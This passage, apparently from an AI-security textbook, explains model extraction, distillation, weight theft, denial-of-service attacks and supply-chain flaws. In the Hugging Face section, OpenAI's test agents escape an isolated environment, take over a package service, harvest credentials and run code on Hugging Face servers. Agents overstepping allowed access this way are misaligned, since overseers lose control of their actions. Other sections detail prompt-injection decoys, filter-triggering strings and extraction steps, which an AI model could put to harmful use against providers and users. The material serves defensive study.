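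The matching test probably overstates how easily someone could recognise a home from two separate visits, because the altered maps came from the originals and not from a new recording. All the results also depend on the robot's own software being trustworthy. An attacker who takes control of the robot can read the images before the software reduces them. Gong and colleagues cite a proposal by Taras and colleagues to use optics that discard unneeded detail before the sensor records anything. An attacker then has no recognisable picture to steal, but the robot can do only the tasks its designers chose the optics for.

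## Theft of the model

Some attackers want the model itself. A copy can save them the cost of training or the price of each query, and lets them look for weaknesses without the owner noticing. An attacker who can only send queries may be able to calculate a small model's parameters, or can train another model on the answers. An attacker who breaks into the owner's computers can copy the weights.

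### Solving for the parameters of a small model

Logistic regression is a common predictive model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. With two features, the model is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b)}}$$

A customer chooses $x_1$ and $x_2$ and receives $p$. They can rearrange the formula so that the unknown parameters stand in a linear equation:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$$

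There are three unknowns, so three well-chosen queries are enough:

| Query $(x_1, x_2)$ | Probability returned | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.50 | $b = 0.5$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.50 | $w_1 = 2.5 - 0.5 = 2$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.50 | $w_2 = -0.5 - 0.5 = -1$ |

The customer can now work out that the model would return 0.8176 for the input (1, 1), and never has to pay for another query.

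Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced the attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. Copying a model with $d$ features takes $d+1$ queries, however many records its owner used to train it. The logistic regressions they tested needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than \$0.10 at Google's prices then. They also attacked two commercial services, where they trained models in their own accounts to stand in for a victim's. On Amazon's service, they needed 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy a model that recognized handwritten digits.

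The equations for a neural network are not linear, so the attacker has to search for weights that reproduce the answers. Tramèr and colleagues used 11,125 queries to copy a small network with 2,225 parameters, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. A decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, has no such equations, but the confidence value it returns often identifies the path an input took. The attacker can then find the questions by changing one feature at a time.

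Rounding the probabilities hardly helps. If the service in the example returned whole percentages, the attacker would calculate weights of 1.95 and −0.98 instead of 2 and −1. Returning only the label is a stronger defence, because the attacker then needs many queries to find each point where the label flips and the weighted sum is therefore zero. Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries against models that returned only labels, but their copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs. At the prices of the time, that increase would have raised the cost of a ten-cent attack to only ten dollars at most.

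### The last layer of a language model

Nobody has copied a large language model this way. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) explains that exact attacks work only on small networks with a simple structure. A language model has far more parameters and more complicated layers. Its input consists of whole tokens, so an attacker cannot change it by a tiny amount and measure the effect.

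The last layer is an exception because it is linear. For a prompt $q$, the earlier layers produce a list of $h$ numbers, $g(q)$, and the last layer turns them into one score for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z = W g(q)$$

The table of weights $W$ has one row per token, perhaps 100,000, and $h$ columns, where $h$ is the width of the model, typically a few thousand. If $h$ were only 2, every list of 100,000 scores would be a combination of the same two columns. After two queries with different prompts, the attacker could write any further list as a combination of the first two. In a real model, this happens after $h$ queries, so the attacker can find the width by counting the queries made before new lists become combinations of earlier ones.

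Computers round their numbers, so the later lists never fit perfectly. The attacker puts the lists side by side in a matrix $Q$ and calculates its singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes. The singular values drop sharply after the last real direction. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the largest drop came at 2,047.

The same calculation also yields the layer. If $H$ contains the hidden numbers for all the prompts, then

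$$Q = WH = U\Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad U\Sigma = WG$$

where $U\Sigma V^{\top}$ is the standard decomposition of a matrix into its singular values and directions, and $G$ is an unknown square matrix. The attacker therefore gets $W$ only up to a linear transformation. Queries cannot reveal $G$, because a model with the last layer $WG$ gives the same scores if its earlier layers produce $G^{-1}g(q)$.

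Commercial services did not return all the scores. OpenAI returned probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers raise the score of tokens they chose, and by raising different tokens in turn Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct the full list. With OpenAI's permission, they tried this on several of its models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
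|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | \$1 | \$4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | \$2 | \$12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | \$200 | \$2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | \$800 | \$8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct. The researchers did not recover the last layer of the two GPT-3.5 models, to protect the weights.

OpenAI and Google then changed their services to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the attack becomes ten times as expensive if a provider forbids customers to adjust scores and see probabilities in the same query. Hiding the probabilities completely does not stop the attack, because an attacker who can still adjust scores can find out how far each token's score must be raised before the model chooses it.

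The attack matters mostly as a demonstration, because it recovers only the model's last layer. In LLaMA 7B, an open model with a vocabulary of 32,000 and a width of 4,096, that layer holds about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the one before it.

### Distillation

A rival can do without the weights if they only want similar abilities. In distillation, they send a model many questions, record its answers and train their own model to produce the same text:

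$$\min_\theta \; -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid q_i)$$

Here $q_i$ is a question, $y_i$ the original model's answer and $\theta$ the weights of the student model. The student can differ from the original in size and design. It becomes more like the original on the kinds of questions the rival asked, but not necessarily on others. Answers that include the original model's reasoning are especially useful because the student can learn the intermediate steps.

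Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model against the terms of service. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek that month in a letter to a US House of Representatives committee, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

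Anthropic later made larger claims. In a letter described by Lawfare, the company attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba. By September, it had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. The two figures cannot be added together because the periods overlap.

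All these numbers come from the company and rest on its judgement of which accounts were fraudulent and who controlled them, neither of which outsiders can check. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six Chinese companies on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Some of the dates in their advisory are hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain part of the discrepancy.

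China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day. It called them baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that US companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* reports that Moonshot declined to comment. Computer Weekly points out that the American companies have also been accused of training on other people's work without permission.

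Even if every figure is right, the number of exchanges does not show how much a rival's model gained from them. The US agencies infer from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector. Measuring its effect would require training the same model with and without the disputed data.

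### Rate limits, altered answers and watermarks

A limit on queries per account works best when the attacker needs many queries and has few accounts. It is less effective at protecting a small logistic regression, because an attacker can copy the model with 41 queries, which look like ordinary use. It is also less effective against large distillation campaigns, which spread their queries across many accounts. Anthropic's February figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a genuine customer could easily reach.

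Providers therefore also look for patterns across accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise them to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and to exchange information with cloud companies and resellers, because the campaigns spread their traffic over many routes. Banning accounts may stop an operator only briefly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that gave biology researchers covert access to Claude. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

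Attackers can get some training data without using accounts of their own. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), foreign developers have been buying logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. A provider that watches only for suspicious customers would not detect this.

The agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers sent to suspected distillers so that their models learn less. This could harm genuine customers whom the provider suspects by mistake. The agencies add that the Chinese companies already check the answers' quality to detect such countermeasures. Hiding token probabilities gives a distiller less information per answer, but a provider cannot hide the text itself because that is what customers pay for.

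A watermark may help to prove copying, though it does not prevent it. At each step of generating text, the provider can use a secret rule to divide the vocabulary in two and make the model slightly favour one half. In 1,000 tokens of text without the watermark, about 500 would come from the favoured half, give or take 16, so a count of 600 would be very unlikely by chance. A student trained on enough watermarked text may acquire the same preference, and the provider could then test for it. But according to Wang and Luan, paraphrasing a text or translating it into another language and back can weaken such signals. A distiller can rewrite the answers before training on them.

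An owner can also mark the model itself by training it to give odd answers to a few secret inputs. This mark is technically a backdoor, and its tendency to survive fine-tuning helps the owner identify a copy that has been modified. It is better suited to detecting stolen weights than distillation, because someone distilling the model is unlikely to query it with the secret inputs. In either case, the owner must be able to query the suspected copy, which a thief who keeps the model for private use will not allow.

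### Theft of the weight files

Someone who copies the weight files gets the exact model. They can run it without limits, fine-tune away its refusals and calculate gradients for attacks on the original. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 13 billion parameters takes up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Larger models take longer to copy, but limiting queries to the model or hiding its output scores does not prevent the copying. The thief needs access to the files, through a stolen password, a flaw in a server or a dishonest employee.

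Encrypting the files protects them in storage, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while they are in use. The processor sets aside a protected area, called an enclave, that other software on the machine, including the operating system, cannot read. Before the owner sends the decryption key, the chip provides a signed statement of which program is running in the enclave. If an intruder has changed the program, the statement does not match the approved program and the owner withholds the key. An approved program can still have faults, however, and the enclave does not correct them.

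Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research what AI security needs most. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks the results by importance. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI comes first, confidential computing fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights eighth. Neither hardware measure is among the top six for cost-effectiveness, so the experts may consider them important but expensive.

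The ranking is based on opinions, not on tests of whether the hardware works. Several of the researchers disclose commercial interests in the field. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another co-founded Watertight AI, which makes monitoring tools for agents. Gekker and colleagues describe an overlap between these interests and the list, mainly for items other than the hardware, such as audits and rules for agents. The research organisation RAND had independent reviewers check the work for bias.

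### Models on machines the attacker owns

A developer can keep a chatbot's weights in a guarded data centre, but a robot that must work without a network connection has to carry its model. Anyone who buys the robot can take it apart, copy its storage and connect instruments to its circuits, with no time limit and no one watching. OpenVLA, a robot control model with about 7 billion parameters, would take up roughly 14 gigabytes. If every robot of a type runs the same weights, an attacker who extracts them from one robot has the model used by all of them, even if each robot has its own encryption key.

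If the files are encrypted, the owner can still measure side channels, which are physical traces of a computation such as its timing, power use or radio emissions. For example, a wider layer takes more operations, so it may take longer to run. Carlini and colleagues cite work in which an attacker who shared a server with a model recovered the sizes of all its hidden layers. Layer sizes are much easier to infer than billions of weights, and they help an attacker build a substitute model.

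The owner of a robot can also distil its model by showing the robot scenes, recording how it moves and training another model on the recordings. They can do this even if the software is locked, because they can record with their own cameras. The robot's speed limits how fast they can collect data. At five actions a second, a million actions take about 56 hours, plus the time someone spends rearranging the scene between tasks. An attacker who can run the model outside the robot can use simulated images and collect data much faster.

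Very little research has been published on the theft of VLAs. It is unclear how many recorded movements a thief would need to make a useful copy, or whether small errors in the copy would add up until the arm missed its target. Estimates based on chatbots may be too low, because an action from OpenVLA contains far less information than a page of text, or too high, because a thief may want only one valuable skill. For many robots, the base model is public, and only the fine-tuning and the demonstrations behind it are secret.

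A stolen copy of a model makes later attacks on it easier. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) notes that an attacker without access to the target's gradients can develop an attack on another model and transfer it, but transferred attacks are usually less effective. A stolen copy provides the gradients and avoids that loss. The attacker can also test an adversarial patch on their own robot until it works, then use it once on someone else's.

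An enclave on the robot makes the weights harder to read, but it protects them less than it would in a data centre. Many enclaves are designed mainly to keep out other software, and their makers do not promise protection against someone who attaches instruments to the memory. A tamper-resistant module goes further by erasing its keys when someone opens it, but it has to tolerate the knocks and vibration of a working robot. Neither stops the owner from recording the robot's movements. A manufacturer could instead keep the model on its own servers, but then the robot depends on the network for every decision and has to send out what its cameras record.

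## Attacks that slow or stop a system

A denial-of-service attack makes a system useless by delaying or preventing its answers, without stealing data or making the answers wrong. Attackers usually do this to a website by sending more requests than its servers can handle, but a single well-chosen input may be enough to do it to an AI system. The input may take far more computation than usual to process, or it may cause the system to refuse to do its task.

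### Lost mail and wasted energy

For a spam filter, availability means that legitimate mail gets through. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes reduces availability without slowing the software. Nelson and colleagues found that poisoning 1% of the training mail made the filter misclassify about 36% of legitimate mail. A user who has to search the spam folder for legitimate mail will probably turn the filter off, which lets the spam through as well.

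Most predictive models are hard to slow down because they do nearly the same calculations for every input. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) looked for exceptions. Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an image that produces fewer zeros inside the network uses more energy. Such images raised the energy use of image classifiers by only a few per cent. Models that process text were much more vulnerable. An odd string of characters can split into many more tokens than an ordinary sentence of the same length, and a translation model may also produce a much longer output. The worst inputs raised the energy use of text models by a factor of 10 to 200.

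An attacker can slow a system without having the model's weights. Shumailov and colleagues sent many inputs, measured the time or energy each one took, and combined and varied the ones that took the most. On Microsoft's Azure translation service, the response time rose from about 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. As a defence, they proposed measuring how much time or energy normal inputs take before deployment and cutting off any input that takes far more.

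### Making a model think longer

Each token that a language model generates takes another pass through the network, so the time for an output of $n$ tokens is roughly

$$t(n) \approx t_0 + \frac{n}{r}$$

where $t_0$ is the time the model needs to process the input and $r$ is the number of tokens it generates per second. Measurements by Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, fit this well. In one of their examples, a model took 8.2 seconds to generate 115 tokens and 47.7 seconds to generate 714. Money follows the same pattern, since providers charge by the token.

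Reasoning models generate intermediate steps before they answer, and providers often hide these steps from the user. An attacker can make the hidden steps longer without changing the visible answer. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) did this with a form of prompt injection that placed a decoy problem, along with a plausible reason to solve it, in a web page or document the model would read. The model worked through the decoy and then answered the user's question as usual.

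The best decoys are not the problems that people find hardest. Three reasoning models used about 21,000 tokens on average for a Sudoku puzzle, but only 8,900 for a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suspect that long tasks with many small, checkable steps work best because the model keeps finding errors and going back. In their main tests, they used a calculation about a sequence of states and rewards. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens without and with this decoy:

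| Model | Questions about a short passage | Questions about a long article |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 160 → 7,440 (46 times) | 570 → 7,150 (13 times) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 160 → 6,120 (39 times) | 450 → 5,820 (13 times) |
| GPT-5 | 150 → 2,940 (20 times) | 560 → 3,610 (6 times) |
| Claude 3.7 | 140 → 2,870 (20 times) | 340 → 1,710 (5 times) |
| Mistral | 260 → 3,490 (13 times) | 1,050 → 3,600 (3 times) |

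The decoy made o1 use about 7,000 extra tokens whatever the user asked, so the increase is as large as a factor of 46 only when the original question was easy. The number of extra tokens is therefore more useful to an operator than the factor. At \$270 per million output tokens, the price that Kumar and colleagues give for GPT-5.5 Pro, 7,000 tokens cost \$1.89 per question. If the user has a flat subscription, the company that runs the application pays this cost.

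A program that searched for better decoys and fitted them to the surrounding text raised GPT-5's reasoning from 560 to 15,500 tokens. Newer models are not more resistant. On the long articles, GPT-5 and o3-mini used the same number of tokens without an attack, but GPT-5 used 66% more than o3-mini when attacked. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900 tokens under attack, more than twice as many as Claude 3.7.

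An attacker does not always need a decoy to slow a system. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites earlier findings that reasoning models can repeat the same reasoning when a question lacks a necessary fact, and that software agents sometimes keep deliberating when they should act.

An agent can also waste tokens by calling tools. In *Breaking Agents* (2024), Zhang, Tan and colleagues used injected text to make agents repeat an action or do irrelevant ones, and the agents failed more than 80% of the time in several scenarios. Kumar and colleagues put decoy problems into the instruction files of coding agents. Reasoning rose from 722 to 9,175 tokens in OpenCode and from 225 to 622 in Claude Code, whose ordinary output also quadrupled. The agents sometimes wrote extra programs to solve the decoys. All the code they produced for the user still passed its tests, so a developer who checked only the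 result would not have noticed the attack.

### Limits, filters and caches

The obvious defence is to limit how many tokens a model can use. This protects the operator's budget, but the attacker may still deny service. If a model is limited to 2,000 tokens and uses all of them on the decoy, the user gets no answer. Kumar and colleagues point out that customers may even pay for these empty or unfinished responses.

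Some models have an adjustable effort setting. On its low setting, o1 used 4,940 reasoning tokens under attack, about half as many as on its high setting but still about 14 times the 350 it normally used. Kumar and colleagues suggest choosing the reasoning budget from the user's question alone, because text from a third party could otherwise make the task seem to need more effort.

Three commercial and open guardrails for prompt injection failed to detect the decoys, which contain nothing harmful. Another defence used a language model to remove irrelevant text. When the attacker had woven the decoy into the article, this filter brought the amount of reasoning back to normal, but it also removed useful facts, and accuracy fell from 60% to 30%. When the decoy was a separate block, reasoning stayed high and accuracy fell to zero. Paraphrasing the text worked better, with reasoning at 0.5 to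 1.5 times its normal level and accuracy at 40% to 50%. These accuracy figures are probably unreliable, since accuracy in the same test rose from 60% to 100% under attack with no defence.

A cache stores an answer and returns it when someone asks the same question again. If 1,000 people ask the same question about a poisoned page, the operator pays for the decoy only once. But the cache doesn't help the first person, and it may miss questions worded differently. An attacker who controls the page can also keep changing it slightly, so the stored answers go out of date.

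### Setting off a safety filter

Text can also stop a model from answering by setting off the classifier that screens its input. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), Zhang, Xiong and Mao searched for harmless-looking text that such a classifier mistakes for a harmful request. Strings of about 30 characters made one classifier, Llama Guard 3, block more than 97% of users' requests. The attacker has to get the string into those requests, for example by altering a template that the application adds to every prompt.

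*Machine Against the RAG* (2024) describes an attack that needs less access. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov added one "blocker" document to a collection that a language model searches. When the search retrieved this document, the model declined to answer the user's question, for instance because it appeared to lack information.

A stricter filter makes the first attack easier. Suppose a classifier gives an ordinary request a danger score of 0.1 and blocks anything above 0.9. The attacker's text has to raise the score by 0.8. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.5 to catch more jailbreaks, the text needs to raise it by only 0.4.

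### A sign that delays a robot

A robot's decision can be wrong because it comes too late. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 15 centimetres while it waits 0.1 seconds for a decision. If the decision takes 2 seconds, the robot travels 3 metres, which may take it past where it should have stopped.

Han and colleagues caused such delays with a printed sign. They searched for text that combines several demands, such as a moral dilemma and a request to work through an algorithm, and tested it on road photographs. The sign might describe a child who is not in the picture. In the 47.7-second example above, the model kept correcting its account of what was visible and what the sign described. It gave the 8.2-second answer when the sign in the same scene had random text.

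Across 3,000 photographs, the four best signs slowed Gemma 3, the model used for the search, by factors of 2.25 to 6.96. They slowed two models not used in the search by factors of 1.15 to 3.11. Decoys from *OverThink*, printed on the same photographs, had almost no effect on those two models, so text that slows a chatbot may not slow a model that reads it through a camera.

The researchers then put a sheet of A3 paper with the text on it about two metres in front of a camera on a small robotic vehicle. Kimi-VL took 4.74 times as long as normal to respond, Qwen3-VL 2.06 times and Gemma 3 2.03 times. The vehicle stood still and each figure is the median of only three runs, so the test shows that the text works through a real camera, but not that it causes collisions. A model that normally takes 8 seconds to respond would be far too slow to steer. It could plan a route while faster software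 handles braking, in which case a delay would mostly leave the robot waiting.

Han and colleagues propose an untested limit on time and tokens, after which a smaller model or a simpler rule takes over. Unlike a chatbot, a robot needs something safe to do when it reaches the limit. An attacker who can slow the main model can also choose when the switch happens.

### Images that freeze a robot arm

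A VLA can stop a robot simply by producing the wrong token. Some of these models mark the end of a movement sequence with a special token, and OpenVLA has one for doing nothing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FreezeVLA*, computed small image perturbations that make such a token the most likely output, whatever the user asks. In simplified form, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon}\; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}}\; P_\theta(\text{freeze} \mid x', p)$$

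where $x$ is the camera image, $x'$ the altered one, $\epsilon$ the limit on each pixel's change, and $\mathcal{P}$ a set of possible instructions. The inner part looks for the wording that is most likely to keep the robot moving. The attack does this by replacing words with synonyms. The outer part then changes the image until even those instructions fail.

They tested images from the LIBERO simulator with a pixel limit of 4/255. Success means that the altered image consistently made the model stop acting on an instruction that the attacker had not used in the search:

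| Model | Random noise | Image computed for one instruction | FreezeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 0% | 20.1% | 73.3% |
| OpenVLA | 8.3% | 17.0% | 95.4% |
| π0 | 0% | 2.5% | 59.8% |

Most of the gain came from computing the image for 20 varied instructions at once. Without the search for difficult synonyms, the attack still achieved 70.1%, 93.4% and 49.1%.

An attacker may find it easier to keep a robot arm frozen than to control its movement, because movement changes the camera's view, which can make the perturbation less effective. Wang and colleagues add that a person or monitor may mistake a frozen robot for one that has finished its task. However, the attacker needs the model's weights and a way to change the pixels of the camera image. Wang and colleagues did not test a printed version of the perturbation or try the attack on a real robot.

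### False warnings

An attacker without any technical knowledge can stop a robot by exploiting its safety behavior. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) inserted short safety warnings into the transcript of a robot's audio input. An attacker could play such a warning through a cheap speaker hidden behind a shelf. The model cannot distinguish it from a colleague's shout, so it stops the robot.

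The tests used a simulated household robot with 25 possible actions, modelled on the software of Unitree's Go2 robot dog. At each decision, the model received a picture of the room, its task and the transcript. These are the shares of decisions in which the most effective warnings made it stop:

| Warnings in the transcript | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5-Nano | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
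| One | 74.2% | 64.6% | 38.3% | 70.0% |
| The same one three times | 80.0% | 59.4% | 29.2% | 43.3% |
| Three different ones | 98.3% | 95.6% | 79.2% | 90.0% |

Combining different warnings worked much better than repeating one. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency, although all come from the same attacker. Weaker phrases succeeded far less often. Across all models and defences, a report of liquid on the floor, which the camera can check, stopped the robot 2.4% of the time, and a report of an overheating motor, which it cannot check, did so 10.9% of the time.

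The researchers tried telling the models to treat all audio as unreliable. This reduced the average stop rate from 67.6% to 11.7%, but the models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazard warnings. Qwen3-VL stopped in only 10% of cases, but in another 88% it used its turn to acknowledge the warning instead of continuing the task, which it also did in many runs without an attack. A rule that required three warnings within five seconds reduced the stop rate to 9.1%, but an attacker who knows the rule can play three warnings in that time.

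Removing Qwen3-VL's safety training did not help either. The modified model stopped in 14.5% of cases, compared with 13.8% for the original. At least in this model, the weakness seems to come from a general tendency to follow instructions. A false warning and a true one can use the same words, so no rule based only on the transcript can distinguish them. The robot needs other evidence, such as a reading from a temperature sensor in the motor or a check that the voice is authorised before the speech is converted to text.

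### When stopping does the harm

Engineers often treat stopping as the safe response to doubt, and for an empty robot arm in a cage it usually is. Suppose a warning is genuine with probability $q$, and stopping prevents the accident. Stopping is then worth its cost if

$$q > \frac{C_{\text{stop}}}{C_{\text{accident}}}$$

If an unnecessary stop costs \$10 and an accident costs \$1 million, the robot should stop for every warning even if only one in 50,000 is genuine. An attacker can therefore send tens of thousands of false warnings for each genuine one before the robot should ignore them. Making the robot more cautious makes the attack easier, because the robot then stops on weaker evidence and the attacker has to fake less.

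For some robots, stopping is itself dangerous. A drone cannot safely switch off its motors in the air, and a walking robot may fall if it switches off its own. A robot that helps a patient out of bed must not freeze halfway. These robots need a safe action, such as landing or lowering the patient, that they can carry out even if their main model is slow or frozen.

Stopping a vehicle can harm people outside it. In July 2023, activists from the group Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the bonnets of Cruise and Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco. The cars stopped and did not move until someone removed the cones. The cones did not endanger passengers, but a stationary car can block a street, and the city's fire department complained that year that robotaxis had obstructed its crews.

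A cautious design can also stop many cars at once without an attacker. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from the company's staff before proceeding. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of requests had delayed replies and added to the congestion. An attacker who could trigger many such requests at once might cause a similar backlog without compromising the cars' software.

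## Weak points in the software, network and suppliers around the model

An attacker who breaks into the software around a model can change its input or answer, or replace its weights. Most of the flaws that let attackers in, such as unsafe file formats, shared passwords and servers that give customers too much access, are also common in other software. What the attacker can do next depends on the kind of AI system.

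### Model files that run code

Python developers often save trained models with pickle, a general file format that stores a list of steps for rebuilding an object. A step can call a function, which runs when a program loads the file. Someone who publishes a model can therefore add a step that gives them control of any computer that loads it. Testing the model's accuracy would not reveal the added step, just as it would not reveal a backdoor.

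*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) tested 10,528 models from Hugging Face, the best-known hub for sharing models, and made 10,096 of them run the researchers' code. Most failures occurred because a library was missing or the file would not load. This test measured how many model files could carry an attack, not how many do, but the study also found 14 malicious models on the hub. *Models Are Codes* (2024) monitored a copy of the hub for three months and found 91 malicious models and nine malicious scripts for loading data sets. Its percentages imply a collection of about 650,000 models, so roughly one in 7,000 was known to be malicious. Fifteen of the 91 hid their code in a feature of the Keras library that lets developers store custom functions inside a network, instead of using pickle.

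The safest remedy is a format such as safetensors, which stores only the weights and a description of their layout. However, over 55% of the models in *Models Are Codes* still used pickle. Hubs scan pickle files, but in the 2024 exploit study Hugging Face had flagged only 38% of the files that used unsafe formats, and *ShadowPickle* (2026) describes malicious files designed to evade scanners. *PickleBall* (2025) tries to make loading a pickle file safe. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a restricted loading mode for the same purpose, but in April 2025 its developers disclosed a flaw, already fixed in version 2.6, that let a malicious file run code even in that mode.

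Even converting a model file to a safe format can be risky, because the converter has to load the unsafe file first. In 2024, the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could use a malicious model to take over a conversion service on Hugging Face, then use the service to propose changes to other people's models.

A predictive model also depends on the libraries that prepare its input, such as the decoder that unpacks each photograph for an image classifier. In 2023, a flaw in libwebp, a decoder for a common image format, allowed a malformed picture to run code in programs that opened it. Pillow, a Python library that many image classifiers use, included this decoder. A successful attack of this kind does more damage than an adversarial perturbation, which changes one answer. An attacker who can run code on the classifier's server may be able to choose every answer, copy the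 weights and read other customers' pictures.

### Model hubs, adapters and connectors

Few organisations train their own foundation model, so most download one or rent access to one. They may also download an adapter, a small set of additional weights from someone else's fine-tuning. An adapter, like a full model, can contain a backdoor or malicious code. Some models on hubs come with their own Python code, which runs with the same permissions as the developer's other programs.

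A model downloaded by name may not be the one the developer tested. In 2025, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks described how, after the owner of an account on a model hub deletes it, someone else can register the account name and upload a different model. Software that downloads the model by name will then fetch the new one. Developers can prevent this by specifying an exact version and checking the file's cryptographic hash.

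Agents add another group of suppliers, the makers of connectors. Connectors are small programs that many agents use to reach email, databases and other services, and they often follow a standard called the Model Context Protocol. The agent's model reads a description of each connector to decide when to use it. A malicious supplier can inject an instruction into that description or change what the connector does.

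In September 2025, Koi Security reported a case of the second kind. An unofficial connector for the email service Postmark had worked properly for 15 versions, but the next version secretly copied every outgoing email to the connector's developer. People were downloading the connector about 1,500 times a week. The language model made no mistake, since it used the right tool for the task. Ordinary malware would have had to search the computer for valuable messages, but here the agent passed them to the connector.

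Agents also need credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, for the services they use. If a hundred agents share one token, their operator cannot easily tell which one misused it, or block one without stopping the rest. The experts interviewed by Gekker and colleagues ranked detailed permission frameworks for agents third in importance among all AI security priorities.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

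A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much AI developers depend on shared suppliers. The intruders were OpenAI's AI agents, which were trying to solve a cybersecurity test, but a human attacker could have used the same weak points.

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents worked in an isolated environment without direct internet access. They could install software through Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI ran on its own machines. Many workloads shared one Artifactory credential. In late June, agents used that credential and an unknown flaw in the service to become its administrators. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, then removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable parts. It resumed the tests on 7 July. By 9 July, an agent had reached the internet through a different flaw in the same service. *Anatomy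 of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) notes that JFrog's release notes later listed eight separate vulnerabilities.

An agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public data set and confirmed that they allowed changes to the users' accounts. Agents then uploaded data sets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal their own files, including production credentials, and later run commands. They ran code on 41 of the servers that process data sets, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained the equivalent of administrator rights over one cluster of machines.

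Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or data sets, and says the company checked its published software and found it clean. The consequences could have been much wider if the intruders had wanted to alter models, because the 14 credentials alone might have let them replace files under names that other developers already trusted.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation for the research organisation METR, in which the three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and focused on how the agents behaved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their assignment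 did not include the misuse of the shared credential in June.

### Messages inside a robot

ROS 2 is the current generation of the Robot Operating System (ROS), the middleware that connects the programs in many robots. Each program, called a node, publishes messages on named channels, called topics, and other nodes subscribe to them. For example, a camera node may publish images, a planner may subscribe to those images and publish a speed, and a motor node may subscribe to the speed. ROS 2 usually carries these messages with the Data Distribution Service (DDS), an industrial messaging standard that lets nodes on a network find each other automatically.

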